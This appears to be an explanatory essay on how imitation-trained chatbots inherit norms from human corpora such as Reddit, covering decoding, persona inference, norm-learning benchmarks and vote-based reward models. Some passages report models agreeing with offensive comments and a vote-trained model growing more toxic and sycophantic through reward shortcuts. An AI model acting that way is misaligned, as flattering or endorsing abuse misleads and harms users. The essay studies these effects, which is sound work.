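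Google's remedy was to adjust a reply's probability by how common the reply is in general. Suppose someone writes, "Can you send me the budget this week?" The invented figures below show the results of dividing each reply's probability for this email by the reply's overall probability, and by the square root of that overall probability.

| Reply | Probability for this email | Overall probability | Full division | Division by square root |
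|---|---|---|---|---|
| I love you | 2% | 2% | 1 | 0.14 |
| Sounds good | 1.5% | 1% | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| I'll send it Friday | 1% | 0.05% | 20 | 0.45 |
| The ledger is in Lisbon | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 100 | 0.10 |

Without any correction, "I love you" scores highest. Dividing fully by each reply's overall probability lowers the score of "I love you" to 1, because it is no more likely after this email than after any other. But the highest score then goes to a bizarre sentence that hardly anyone writes. The milder correction ranks the sensible answer first. Kannan and colleagues also describe their own adjustment as light.

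A likely and specific reply can still be unsuitable. Kannan and colleagues give "thanks hon!" and "Leave me alone" as examples of replies that are common in real email but that Google did not want to suggest, so they limited the program to a prepared set of replies that met their standards for style and tone. According to *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017), a later version also included a negative suggestion if the other two were affirmative, and vice versa. The model learned from people's emails how often they agree to things, but Google decided that users should always have an easy way to say no.

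Open-ended chatbots had a similar problem. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a model on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. When they asked for its name, its top answer was "I don't know", with an average log-probability of −0.91, compared with −1.58 for "My name is John". Only 0.45% of the sentences in the training data contained "I don't know", but it still ranked first because the characters gave many different names, which made each one less likely.

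Li and colleagues chose the reply with the highest value of

log p(reply | message) − λ log p(reply)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty for common replies. Full division corresponds to λ = 1 and division by the square root to λ = 0.5. The penalty also fell on ordinary fluent phrasing, which led to ungrammatical replies, so the researchers applied it only to the first few words. Another version ranked candidate replies partly by how well a second model could guess the message from each one, the method that DialoGPT later used. On Twitter conversations, this version raised the number of different two-word sequences, as a share of all the words generated, from 0.107 to 0.270. Its replies also overlapped more with those that people had written.

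These corrections make a model less boring, but they also change its norms. Much ordinary politeness consists of phrases that suit many messages, such as "thank you", "I'm sorry" and "no problem", so a strong penalty on common replies could make a chatbot less courteous than the people it imitates. The published results measure variety and similarity to human replies, which might not reveal a loss of courtesy.

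### Errors over a long conversation

Each reply becomes part of the conversation that a chatbot must answer next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed how this kind of feedback can make errors compound. Suppose an imitator makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in situations that its demonstrators also faced. Its first mistake may lead to a situation missing from the demonstrations, and it may then get every later step wrong. Over H steps, the expected number of mistakes can therefore reach about H²ε, rather than Hε. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, that is up to 10 mistakes instead of 0.1.

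In a conversation, the chatbot's mistake might be a sarcastic remark to someone who wanted sympathy. Such remarks occur mostly in hostile threads in the corpus, so the most likely continuation is more hostility. One such remark can move the chatbot from one group's norms to another's.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the quadratic estimate is too pessimistic for training on log-probability. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that the imitator's shortfall in total reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

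8R × log(2|Π| / δ) / n

Here R is the largest total reward possible, |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent, and n is the number of recorded sequences. The length H does not appear, but if each step earns its own reward, R grows in proportion to H, so growth is still linear rather than quadratic. The result requires a model that can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly. To keep |Π| from growing with length, the model should also use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. Foster and colleagues compared the probabilities of whole sequences, whereas the earlier analysis counted mistakes one step at a time.

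A crowd is harder to imitate than a demonstrator who always responds to a given message in the same way, because its members respond differently. Foster and colleagues found that the error in imitating a varied demonstrator generally shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so halving it takes four times as many conversations, rather than the twice as many needed for a consistent one. When every step counts toward the reward, the number of conversations needed can grow with the square of their length in the worst case.

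Rohatgi and colleagues then examined models that cannot represent their target exactly, as is surely the case for any model of all the text on the internet. They proved that training such models on next-word prediction can multiply the unavoidable error by a factor that grows with the length of the text. Modifying the objective can limit this to roughly linear growth, but no objective of this type can do better. Errors therefore compound less severely than people once feared, but good norms in a chatbot's first reply are still only weak evidence that its twentieth will follow them.

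### Majority votes in chess

On the forum, a low temperature removed one side of a disagreement, but it can also remove mistakes. Zhang and colleagues showed this by training chess models on games from the website Lichess, using only players below a certain rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. The researchers use the term transcendence for an imitator outperforming every demonstrator.

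They also proved that this cannot happen at a temperature of 1 when all demonstrators have equal weight in every situation. The imitator's expected score is then the average of the demonstrators' scores, which cannot exceed the best of them. A low temperature works like a majority vote. Suppose that in some position each player finds the good move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six blunders, each 10% of the time. A model that samples from these moves plays the good move 40% of the time, but a model that always picks the most likely move plays it every time. If the players all made the same blunder the other 60% of the time, the second model would always make that blunder.

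The chess results fit this explanation. Lowering the temperature helped a lot in a few positions and little in most. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because stronger players' moves vary less. Abreu and colleagues tested the same idea with invented facts. They simulated 100 experts, each of whom knew 20% of the facts and made random errors about the rest. A model trained on their statements answered over 80% of questions correctly with greedy decoding, but did only about as well as a single expert at a temperature of 1. They caution that real people who lack expertise often share the same misconceptions.

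### Whether disagreements about norms are errors

The chess results apply only partly to norms. Chess players who disagree about a move still agree on what counts as winning, but no such agreed standard exists for whether someone may look through a partner's phone.

Some of the variation in a forum comes from what the writers themselves would consider mistakes. People misread posts, miss jokes or write things in anger that they later regret. Newcomers break rules they have not yet learned. If people make different mistakes, sampling from the model at a low temperature can produce replies that follow the community's norms more reliably than most members do.

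Averaging over a community's members does not remove a prejudice they share. If most of them mock the same group of people, mockery is the most likely reply, and sampling at a low temperature makes it more frequent. Outsiders may call this an error, but the members' errors are correlated, so a majority vote among them will not correct it.

Each of the 30 approving members of the imaginary forum wrote five comments, all approving, so their opinions are not random mistakes either. If they were, the same person would sometimes approve and sometimes disapprove. Developers can check for this in a real corpus that records who wrote each comment. There may be noise to remove if people contradict themselves from one day to the next. If each person is consistent but people disagree with one another, greedy decoding produces the view with the most comments, which on this forum is the view of the smaller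 group.

Abreu and colleagues describe another way an imitator can surpass its demonstrators, which depends on who chooses to speak. A lawyer, for example, is more likely than other people to comment on a question of law. With two demonstrators, the condition is that whoever gives the better answer in a situation also tends to supply more examples of it. Something similar may hold for some norms. People who have lost a parent may be more likely to reply to someone in mourning and may know better what to say. But there is little reason to think that the people who argue most about whether it is acceptable to look through a partner's phone have thought about it best.

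### Recent theory on mixed demonstrators

Theorists have recently paid more attention to demonstrators who differ from one another. Their methods rest on different assumptions about why people differ, and for norms these assumptions matter more than the details of the algorithms.

In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) assume that all demonstrators mix the same optimal policy with the same inferior one, and differ only in how often they follow the optimal one. They train a classifier to guess which demonstrator produced each action, and use the differences between demonstrators to estimate how skilled each one is and how good each action is. In simulated control tasks, it worked about as well as methods trained only on optimal examples, even when the demonstrators followed the optimal policy just 5% to 15% of the time.

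The classifier can separate two patterns of behavior but cannot identify which one is good. Pan and colleagues resolve this by asking an expert about a few examples, and they say a single answer can be enough. Anyone can supply that answer for a robot that has to walk. On the forum, however, the classifier might separate approving comments from disapproving ones, and whoever decided which were good would be choosing the norm.

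Mixing demonstrations from different people can make them less useful for training, even when those people have the same goal. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) compared recordings from better and worse operators of a robot. On one task, a set split evenly between the two groups had to be 13% larger than the value of each group's demonstrations on their own would predict.

Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, assume instead that all demonstrators are experts with different priorities. One driver may care most about speed and another about safety, and neither could do better on one without doing worse on the other. A model trained on both may drive fast in some places and cautiously in others, which serves neither aim. The researchers proved that even with unlimited data, such a model can score lower than another policy on every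 objective at once, by a third of the highest possible score.

A conversation can go wrong in the same way. Some friends respond to bad news with jokes and others with sympathy, and either can be comforting. Someone who switches between the two from one message to the next may seem callous to everyone. However, the proof concerns policies that consider only the current state of the world, and a language model can also use its own earlier replies. If it begins with sympathy, it is more likely to continue that way, so the danger is probably smaller than in the theorem's worst case.

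Sheebaelhamd and colleagues propose pooling the data where the experts agree and keeping it separate where they have been seen to differ, which produces one policy for each expert. On the forum, this would mean learning from all 100 members on the many matters they agree about and training separate versions for the two camps on phones. The method requires each post to be labeled by author. It also requires situations that recur, and people rarely write the same post twice, so developers would have to decide which posts count as the same situation. They would also have to decide which version to give a user who has not said which camp they belong to.

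## How the conversation so far changes whose norms appear

Through imitation training, a capable generative model learns to weight people's norms differently depending on the situation, rather than apply the same average everywhere. For a chatbot, the situation includes everything written in the conversation so far. Two users who ask the same thing in different words can therefore get replies that follow different communities' norms.

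### Inferring a community from one word

Suppose a corpus contains two forums where people post about failing a driving test. 80% of these posts are on a support forum for learner drivers, where 90% of replies offer comfort and 10% make a joke. The other 20% are on a football forum, where 10% of replies offer comfort and 90% make a joke. If a post doesn't show which forum it came from, a model that imitates the corpus perfectly will joke 26% of the time (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90%).

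Now a user writes, "Failed my driving test again, lads." Suppose "lads" occurs in 10% of such posts on the football forum but only 0.5% of those on the support forum. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, multiplies each forum's share of the posts by how often its members use the word:

football : support = (0.20 × 0.10) : (0.80 × 0.005) = 5 : 1

The probability that the message belongs on the football forum rises from 20% to 83%, and the probability of a joke rises from 26% to 77%.

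The training objective rewards this inference. For messages containing "lads", a model that ignored the word would give the recorded kind of reply an average log-probability of −1.10, compared with −0.54 for a model that used it. But the word is only evidence of how people usually respond to such messages, so a user who is close to tears and writes "lads" will still probably get a joke.

A second, independent phrase that was equally strong evidence would raise the odds to 100 to 1. Each extra clue seems to shift real models less than this. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses the same kind of odds to describe how a model takes on a persona, but its model gives repeated examples less weight than an ideal Bayesian reasoner would.

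A few clues in a prompt are sometimes enough for a model to identify a single website. In *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, the pseudonymous researcher janus recalls that the base version of GPT-4 gave substantial probability only to commenters from LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, although the prompt never mentioned the site. This is an anecdote about one prompt, and LessWrong's users have an unusually distinctive writing style.

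### One model, many speakers

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) tested this kind of inference with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles without author labels. Of the articles it then generated, 31% were consistent with the first kind of author, 33% with the second, and 36% only with the third. A simple classifier applied to the network's internal state partway through an article identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first kind of author, 89% of its statements matched that author's beliefs.

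Neither set of statements was a belief of the network as a whole, since its articles contradicted one another. Andreas argues that the same is true of models trained on people who disagree, and that beliefs belong to the individual authors a model represents in context. But real models can contradict themselves even within a single text. In one of Andreas's examples, GPT-3 wrote about someone who had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, even though their mother had always made it for them.

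Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chatbot's character to the hidden object in a game of twenty questions. A person playing the game chooses an object at the start, but a chatbot may choose none and just give answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the guesser gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. Similarly, the conversation so far rules out some characters, but several usually remain possible. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot with hidden notes could record an object and keep to it.

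They also reject the idea that an abusive reply provoked by a user reveals what the model is really like. The reply shows that the model learned to produce abusive characters and that this conversation led to one. That is still worth knowing, especially if ordinary users can provoke such replies by accident.

*Simulators* (janus, 2022) distinguishes the model, or simulator, from the characters it produces, or simulacra. The simulator resembles the laws of physics, which govern how things move without favoring any of them. On this view, a prompt can do more than select one of the demonstrators. Most prompts never occurred in the training text, and every word the model adds changes the prompt for the next one. A model can therefore produce speakers who match nobody in the corpus, such as a medieval monk with opinions about looking through a partner's phone. The monk's norms would come from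 whatever people have written about monks, so they may reflect the ideas of novelists more than those of real monks.

### Predicting people and being like them

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are predictors not imitators* that predicting people takes different abilities from being like them, and often greater ones. Someone asked for a nonsense word can write anything, but a model has to predict which word that person will choose. Someone listing large numbers beside their prime factors can start with the primes and multiply them, but a model that sees the product first has to factor it. People also spend hours on passages that a model must predict one token at a time. Predicting people's mistakes takes knowledge too, and Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who can reproduce someone's errors without being prone to them.

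This argument also applies to norms. To predict a bully's next comment, a model needs some grasp of what will hurt, and to predict the moderator's response, it needs to represent what the forum forbids. Predicting the bully accurately is therefore weak evidence that the model will bully anyone in other conversations.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that a training objective reveals very little about what a model will learn. Someone's random errors may be impossible to predict, and the easiest way to predict their systematic errors may be to copy the process that produces them. In that case, a model that predicted people well would also resemble them in practice. Yudkowsky's argument shows that training can reward abilities beyond those of the people in the corpus, but it doesn't show how a particular model makes its predictions. The difference between predicting people and resembling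 them may not matter to the person who receives a chatbot's reply, because the reply is drawn from the model's predictions and can be insulting either way.

### The default voice

A model that can produce many speakers may still have a default one. Bayes' rule starts with a probability for each speaker, and when the conversation contains few clues, these largely determine which speaker appears. In the driving test example, comfort was the default because more of the posts came from the support forum.

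For a base model, these probabilities come mainly from the corpus, and a short prompt leaves a wide range of speakers possible. Developers narrow that range in a finished assistant, often by placing hidden text before the conversation to describe the character the chatbot should play. They also use post-training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes post-training as bringing out and refining one assistant character from the many that a model learned in pretraining.

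Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, argue that once a model is trained as an assistant, its personality depends little on context. They compared seven open models before and after this training, using more than 4,000 points in conversations from Reddit, chats with AI systems and dialogues in which people worked on a task. The base models assigned about the same probability per token to human replies as to their own. The assistants assigned high probability to their own replies and much lower probability to human replies, even though the researchers had instructed them to continue as the human user. The largest model had 24 billion parameters, so larger models may be better at writing in a voice other than the assistant's.

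The researchers also combined the two kinds of model. The base model wrote several candidate replies, and an assistant chose one without rewriting it. This combination gave the best overall accuracy and variety in their experiments. The assistant's norms can also influence which reply it chooses, much as XiaoIce's ranker could favor certain replies that people had written.

### Matching a partner's style

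People often adjust their language to resemble that of the person they are talking to, which linguists call convergence. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) tested whether models do the same. They took conversations from film scripts, radio interviews and a collection of everyday dialogues, and had 16 models replace one of the two speakers after at least five turns. They compared each model's reply with the original human reply and with a random line from the same collection.

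One measure was similarity in length:

similarity = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

Here a is the length of the reply and b is the length of the message before it. An 8-word reply to a 12-word message scores 0.8. Other measures covered repeated words, proper nouns and grammatical words such as pronouns and articles.

The models usually matched their partner more closely than a random line did, and often more closely than the human did. Across the 48 combinations of model and collection, they matched the partner's length significantly more closely than the human did in 62.5%, and reused the partner's words significantly more in 79.2%. Base models generally converged more than assistants, as one would expect if post-training gives a model a more consistent style.

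Some of this apparent matching is coincidental, because words such as "some" and "many" were rare both in the base models' messages and in most of the messages they were answering. But the models also matched the earlier turns of the speaker they had replaced more closely than the partner's, just as people match their own earlier turns more closely. This suggests that the models track whose turn it is as well as copying recent text. Shared word habits are still only weak evidence of shared norms, since two people can write equally short messages, one to console and the other to mock.

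### Learning a group's unstated rules

*LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) tested norms more directly, using 38 invented group chats. In each chat of 20 to 34 messages, the members follow an unstated rule two or three times. One group answers yes-or-no questions with a single word, and another responds to bad news with sarcastic enthusiasm. The model then has to write the next message as a member of the group.

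The researchers kept only chats whose last message, without examples of the group following the rule, had led an assistant to break it. A model therefore had to depart from the usual assistant reply to succeed. They sampled three replies for each chat and counted a success if a second model judged that at least two followed the rule. The table shows the percentage of successes with a plain prompt and with a hint that the chat might contain a repeated pattern or norm.

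| Model | Plain prompt | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8 | 84.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4 | 81.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8 | 47.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.9 | 36.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.1 | 31.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Average | 33.2 | 46.1 |

Asking the models to fit the chat's tone and habits, without mentioning norms, did not help on average. The two best models could evidently infer most of the rules, but often didn't apply them until the prompt suggested looking for a rule. A low score with a plain prompt may therefore be due more to a model's strong default voice than to an inability to infer the group's rules.

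With only 38 chats, small differences between models mean little. Gemini models also did both the screening and the judging, which makes Gemini's own score harder to interpret. The researchers checked 100 judgments by hand and agreed with 85. In most of the other 15, the judge had wrongly failed the reply. Rescoring with Claude Opus 4.8 left the overall pattern unchanged.

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) used rules that no model could recognize from its training data. A newcomer, a small model, joined two AI agents to debate difficult exam questions. The two agents followed an arbitrary rule, such as including a certain symbol or writing "plok" instead of "therefore". They replied "No response." if the newcomer broke the rule, but shared their reasoning if it complied, which improved its answers.

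A newcomer that could only consult a record of the last ten debates mostly failed to follow the rules, even with a much stronger model. The researchers then added a component that rewrote the newcomer's messages to fit the community. The best design, which simply edited each message to resemble the other agents', followed the rules about 61% of the time. Across all designs, newcomers followed rules about using a word an exact number of times only 17% of the time.

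The researchers gave individual agents habits that nobody enforced. The better a newcomer followed the real rule, the more of these habits it copied. In one case, the component's written summary of the rule included the required symbol, but also another symbol and two words that were only personal habits. Copying continued when the researchers limited messages to 200 words and introduced wasteful habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Under these conditions, the performance of Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model in the earlier trials, fell by more than half on both the questions and the rule. Children also copy pointless actions, but less when copying has a downside.

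In the terms of Cialdini and colleagues, the newcomers learned what members did without distinguishing what members enforced. On a forum, such a system might treat one regular's habit of insulting people as a rule of the community. The meaningless rules make this a harsh test. A model that joins an ordinary support group has an easier task, because it can draw on thousands of similar groups in its corpus.

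### Telling simulated threads from real ones

In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 participants a real Reddit thread beside a simulated one with the same topic, length and structure. The simulated threads came from two models released in 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, which had instructions to behave like Reddit users but no individual personas. Across 1,205 judgments, participants identified the human thread 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were right 66% of the time when the other thread came from GPT-4o and 56% of the time when it came from Llama 3 70B.

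The researchers also asked participants how they had recognized the simulated threads. Among the 58 most accurate participants, about half mentioned tone, such as a lack of sarcasm or humor, and about a fifth mentioned formality. Another fifth mentioned a lack of personality or too much agreement. Several of these clues concern norms as well as style. A simulated thread can look plausible to most readers and still make a community seem kinder and more united than it is. This could mislead researchers who use such threads to study how people would react to a new moderation policy.

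### One prompt samples one speaker

An evaluator who sends a model one prompt and reads one reply sees only one of the speakers the model can produce. In the driving test example, an evaluator who used the plain message would report that the model mostly offers comfort, while one who added "lads" would report that it mostly jokes. Each report would be accurate for the prompt used. Even with the plain message, three separate replies would all offer comfort 41% of the time, so a small sample could easily miss the jokes.

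Twenty answers from one conversation may be closer to an interview with one person than to a survey of twenty people, because the first reply becomes evidence about who is speaking. Examiners should start a new conversation for each sample and phrase the same question as several different communities would. They should also record any hidden instructions and report the results for each wording before averaging them, since the average depends on which prompts they chose.

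## Who writes, who replies and what gets upvoted

Which speakers a model can imitate depends on whose conversations are in its corpus. Developers who train on a platform such as Reddit inherit its users' choices about whether to post, whom to answer and what to vote for, so it matters who those users are. Reddit's chief operating officer, Jen Wong, argues that AI needs this human judgment, and Euronews' *‘The taste layer of the internet’* (2026) takes its title from her description of the site.

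### Who uses Reddit and X

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,022 American adults, 26% said they used Reddit, up from 18% in 2021, and 21% said they used X (Gottfried and Park, 2025, *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025*). In the same survey, about 40% of adults with a college degree used Reddit, compared with 28% of those with some college education and 15% of those with a high school diploma or less. Reddit's users are also more likely than other Americans to be young, male and Democratic. Wong says people typically join as young adults and mature with the site (Pringle, 2026, *Reddit's share price has taken a battering this year*).

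A platform's mix of users can change quickly. In 2023, 26% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans used X. By 2025, 19% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans did, so posts from those two years come from politically different groups.

Frequent users can also differ from the wider population more than occasional users do. In a second Pew survey, 15% of men and 6% of women said they visited X every day. If the US population has equal numbers of men and women, about 70% of X's daily American users are men.

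These figures cover only US users of the platforms, many of whom may never post. A developer can use them to see which groups are likely to be missing from a corpus, but not to work out how much of the text each group wrote.

### How a few accounts write most of the posts

Posting is far more unequal than use. About 10% of users write roughly 97% of political tweets, according to an article by the psychologist Jay Van Bavel quoted in Birchtree's *It's just a slice*. That means a user in this group writes, on average, about 290 times as many political tweets as a user outside it. The University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026) gives a similar figure of over 90% for political content online.

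Unequal posting distorts norms only if the people who post most differ from everyone else. On a support forum, the most active member may be a volunteer with ordinary views. But in *Are a few people ruining the internet for the rest of us?* (2025), Van Bavel argues that social media amplifies the most extreme voices and mutes moderate ones. The article is based on research in *Inside the funhouse mirror factory* (Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel, 2024). *Inside the funhouse mirror factory* concludes that norms on social media are often more extreme than norms offline. Users then misjudge what other people think, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance.

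People who use social media can compare what they read there with what their neighbors and colleagues say, but a model trained only on the platform's text has nothing to compare it with. That text may also include posts in which users mistakenly claim that "everyone" holds a view that only the most active accounts express.

Knowt's *Funhouse Mirror Factory*, a set of study notes on the same research, reports that 3% of active accounts are toxic but produce 33% of all content. If a developer gave every account equal total weight, these accounts' share would fall from 33% to 3%. Toxic comments wouldn't necessarily fall by as much, because an account that is sometimes toxic may also write plenty of harmless comments. The notes also report that 74% of online conflicts start in 1% of communities, so leaving out a few communities might reduce hostility more than reweighting thousands of accounts.

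### Why replies often agree with offensive comments

The people who answer a comment may also differ from those who read it. *Just Say No* (Baheti, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined this with 2,000 Reddit threads from 2019, half from Reddit as a whole and half from ten subreddits with many offensive comments. The researchers had DialoGPT and GPT-3 each add a reply to every thread. Five crowd workers per thread then judged whether each comment was offensive, and whether it agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral toward each earlier comment.

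Of the human replies to offensive comments, 42% agreed with the comment, compared with 13% of replies to safe comments. DialoGPT and GPT-3 were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one, so they had apparently learned a weaker form of the same pattern.

Baheti and colleagues suggest that people who object to an offensive comment tend to ignore it, while people who agree are more willing to reply. Suppose 100 people read such a comment. Ten agree, and 40% of them reply, which produces 4 agreeing replies. Ninety object, but only 5% of them reply, which produces 4.5 objections on average. The share of replies that agree is then

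4 / (4 + 4.5) = 47%

A model that learned these replies perfectly and sampled from them would agree 47% of the time, although 90% of the readers objected. Collecting more threads would not fix this, because they would still leave out the readers who don't reply.

The same replies could come from a group in which 47% of readers agree and everyone is equally likely to respond. That is plausible in a subreddit that attracts people with similar views. The text of the replies is not enough to tell the two explanations apart, and Baheti and colleagues did not test their hypothesis directly. A survey of readers could help. Votes could too, because someone who dislikes a comment can downvote it without getting into an argument.

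The word "offensive" also covers a wide range of comments. In one test thread, a basketball fan ranted about a player, and Facebook's chatbot Blender replied that it didn't like him either, and that he was a great player who flopped a lot. The researchers counted this as agreement with an offensive comment, but it is much milder than endorsing hatred of a minority.

The crowd workers often disagreed about stance. Any two gave the same label 85% of the time, but most comments were neutral, so they would often have matched by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for this, was only 0.22 for stance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That implies chance alone would have produced matching labels about 81% of the time. The researchers counted a reply as agreeing if at least two of the five workers said so. These combined labels still matched a careful annotator's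 labels well on 40 threads.

The choice of threads may have exaggerated the difference too. For half of the sample, the researchers picked threads in which a classifier had judged the last comment offensive. About 91% of replies that agreed with an offensive comment were labeled offensive, so this method probably oversampled them. But when the researchers applied their own classifiers to 5 million threads, they again found that people agreed about three times as often with offensive comments as with other comments. The classifiers were poor at recognizing agreement, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its exact size.

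The researchers then tried to make DialoGPT agree less by fine-tuning it on replies that their classifiers had labeled safe and neutral. Two annotators compared the fine-tuned model with the original and with Blender, which Facebook had trained first on Reddit and then on polite conversations. The table shows the percentage of each kind of reply across 250 offensive threads.

| Model | Agreed | Disagreed | Offensive |
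|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 21.2 | 7.2 | 26.0 |
| DialoGPT after fine-tuning | 17.2 | 8.4 | 18.4 |
| Blender | 26.0 | 14.4 | 13.6 |

Fine-tuning reduced agreeing replies from 53 to 43, a difference small enough to be due to chance. It reduced offensive replies more clearly. Blender was the least offensive of the three models but agreed the most, often with phrases such as "I know, right?" A developer who measured only rude language would have missed the agreement. DialoGPT's blocklist had a similar limit, since only about 3% of the model's offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 66% of Reddit users' offensive replies.

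The fine-tuned model mostly learned to avoid taking a position. The researchers had left disagreeing replies out of the training data because their classifiers could confidently identify only about 10,000 of them in the 5 million threads. If objectors rarely reply, a developer who wants a model to object politely will have few examples to train it on.

These models are several years old, and developers now put chatbots through much more post-training. But newer models also learn from threads in which some readers didn't comment, so the problem with the corpus remains.

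### What upvotes favor

Votes let more readers express an opinion, which makes them an appealing way to select text. OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 language model, on WebText, a corpus of web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, the points Reddit awards based on votes. OpenAI took this score as a sign that people had found a page worthwhile. Reddit users thus influenced the model by selecting text written elsewhere, and a page needed the approval of only a few of them.

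*Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (Goyal, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) examined which comments people on Reddit reward. The researchers took 16,000 comments from 80 popular subreddits, half from 2016 and half from 2022. Each comment scored higher than 95% of those in its subreddit that year. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to name up to three traits that might explain the votes. Two people checked a sample and found that 77% of the traits were present.

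GPT-4o labeled about 42% of the comments as humorous and 48% as relatable. In 2022, humor appeared among the top comments of every subreddit except r/legaladvice. But this part of the study examined only popular comments. If 42% of unpopular comments were also funny, votes would not favor humor. The results show what text a developer would get by keeping popular comments, but not how much the votes changed it.

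In a second part of the study, the researchers compared popular comments with less popular ones, scoring each for prosociality (how supportive, agreeable and polite it was). Among subreddits where prosociality and upvoting had a statistically significant relationship, more prosocial comments were less likely to be highly upvoted in 76% in 2016 and 82% in 2022. Clear exceptions included r/aww, a subreddit for cute animals, and r/science in 2016.

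A prosocial reply such as "thanks, I agree" may get few upvotes because it gives other readers little reason to vote for it, not because the community dislikes kindness. A developer who kept only top comments would still lose many of these small courtesies, for much the same reason that a penalty on common replies could make a chatbot less polite.

The top comments also included some abuse. GPT-4o could not explain the votes on 135 comments, and the researchers attributed 58 of these cases to offensive or derogatory language and 25 to personal attacks. The abusive comments make up under 1% of the sample, but the count depends on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to avoid endorsing such language. The count may leave out other abusive comments that GPT-4o could also describe as funny.

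Reddit's scores also hide disagreement. A comment with 500 upvotes and 480 downvotes has a score of 20, the same as one with 20 upvotes and no downvotes. A developer who selects text by score treats the two as equally good examples, even though almost half the votes on the first were downvotes.

### Training a model on votes

Votes can also influence a model without selecting any of the text it reads. *KARMA* (Scott and Roberts, 2026) used votes on about 400,000 comments from 14,000 Reddit communities to train a reward model, which scores replies so that another model can learn to write higher-scoring ones. A comment counted as rewarding if its Reddit score was at least 40% of the score of the comment it answered, so a reply to a comment with 100 points needed 40 points, and a reply to one with 2 points needed 1. The reward model classified 71% of new comments correctly.

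Scott and Roberts then used the reward model to train six language models in two ways. One version of each model replied to ordinary chatbot conversations, and the other replied to Reddit threads. Both received higher rewards for replies that the reward model predicted Reddit's users would upvote. The first version can show what a model learns from the votes without further exposure to Reddit's text, though the original models may have learned from some of that text in pretraining.

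Both versions did better than the originals at recognizing humor, but the improvements were tiny. Falcon-7B, for example, rose from 0.512 to 0.528 with ordinary chats and 0.535 with Reddit threads. If half the test examples are jokes, guessing would score 0.5. The test also doesn't measure whether a model knows when a joke would be welcome.

The results for toxicity and truthfulness were larger and less consistent. Lower scores are better for toxicity and higher scores are better for truthfulness, so a truthfulness score of −20 is better than −30.

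| Model | Toxicity: original | Ordinary chats | Reddit threads | Truthfulness: original | Ordinary chats | Reddit threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-1B | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.070 | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.068 | 0.038 | 0.078 | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
| LLaMA-8B | 0.069 | 0.070 | 0.093 | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.095 | 0.061 | 0.028 | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 |
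| Pythia-1B | 0.071 | 0.053 | 0.037 | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.078 | 0.039 | 0.057 | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

Toxicity fell in five of the six models when they were trained with ordinary chats, which is some evidence that Reddit's votes do not simply reward abuse. When they were trained with Reddit threads, toxicity rose in three models and fell in three, so the conversations used in training mattered as well as the votes.

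Truthfulness fell in every model trained on ordinary chats, but rose in all three Pythia models when they were trained on Reddit threads. This contradicts Scott and Roberts's conclusion that factuality declined under all conditions. They also conclude that votes themselves reward misconceptions, but they did not train the same models on ordinary chats with an unrelated reward, so some of the decline may come from this kind of training in general. The models' scores on a broad test of knowledge hardly changed, which suggests that they retained most of their knowledge.

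When the researchers gave the reward model each comment's subreddit and posting time, it predicted votes more accurately. Yet a Falcon-1B model trained with it became more toxic than the original and more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Scott and Roberts think the extra information let the reward model rely on shortcuts, such as which subreddits give high scores, instead of on whether a reply suited the conversation.

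However, when the subreddit is hidden and a conversation gives few other clues about its community, the reward model will tend to learn a compromise between groups that vote differently.

### Different communities on one platform

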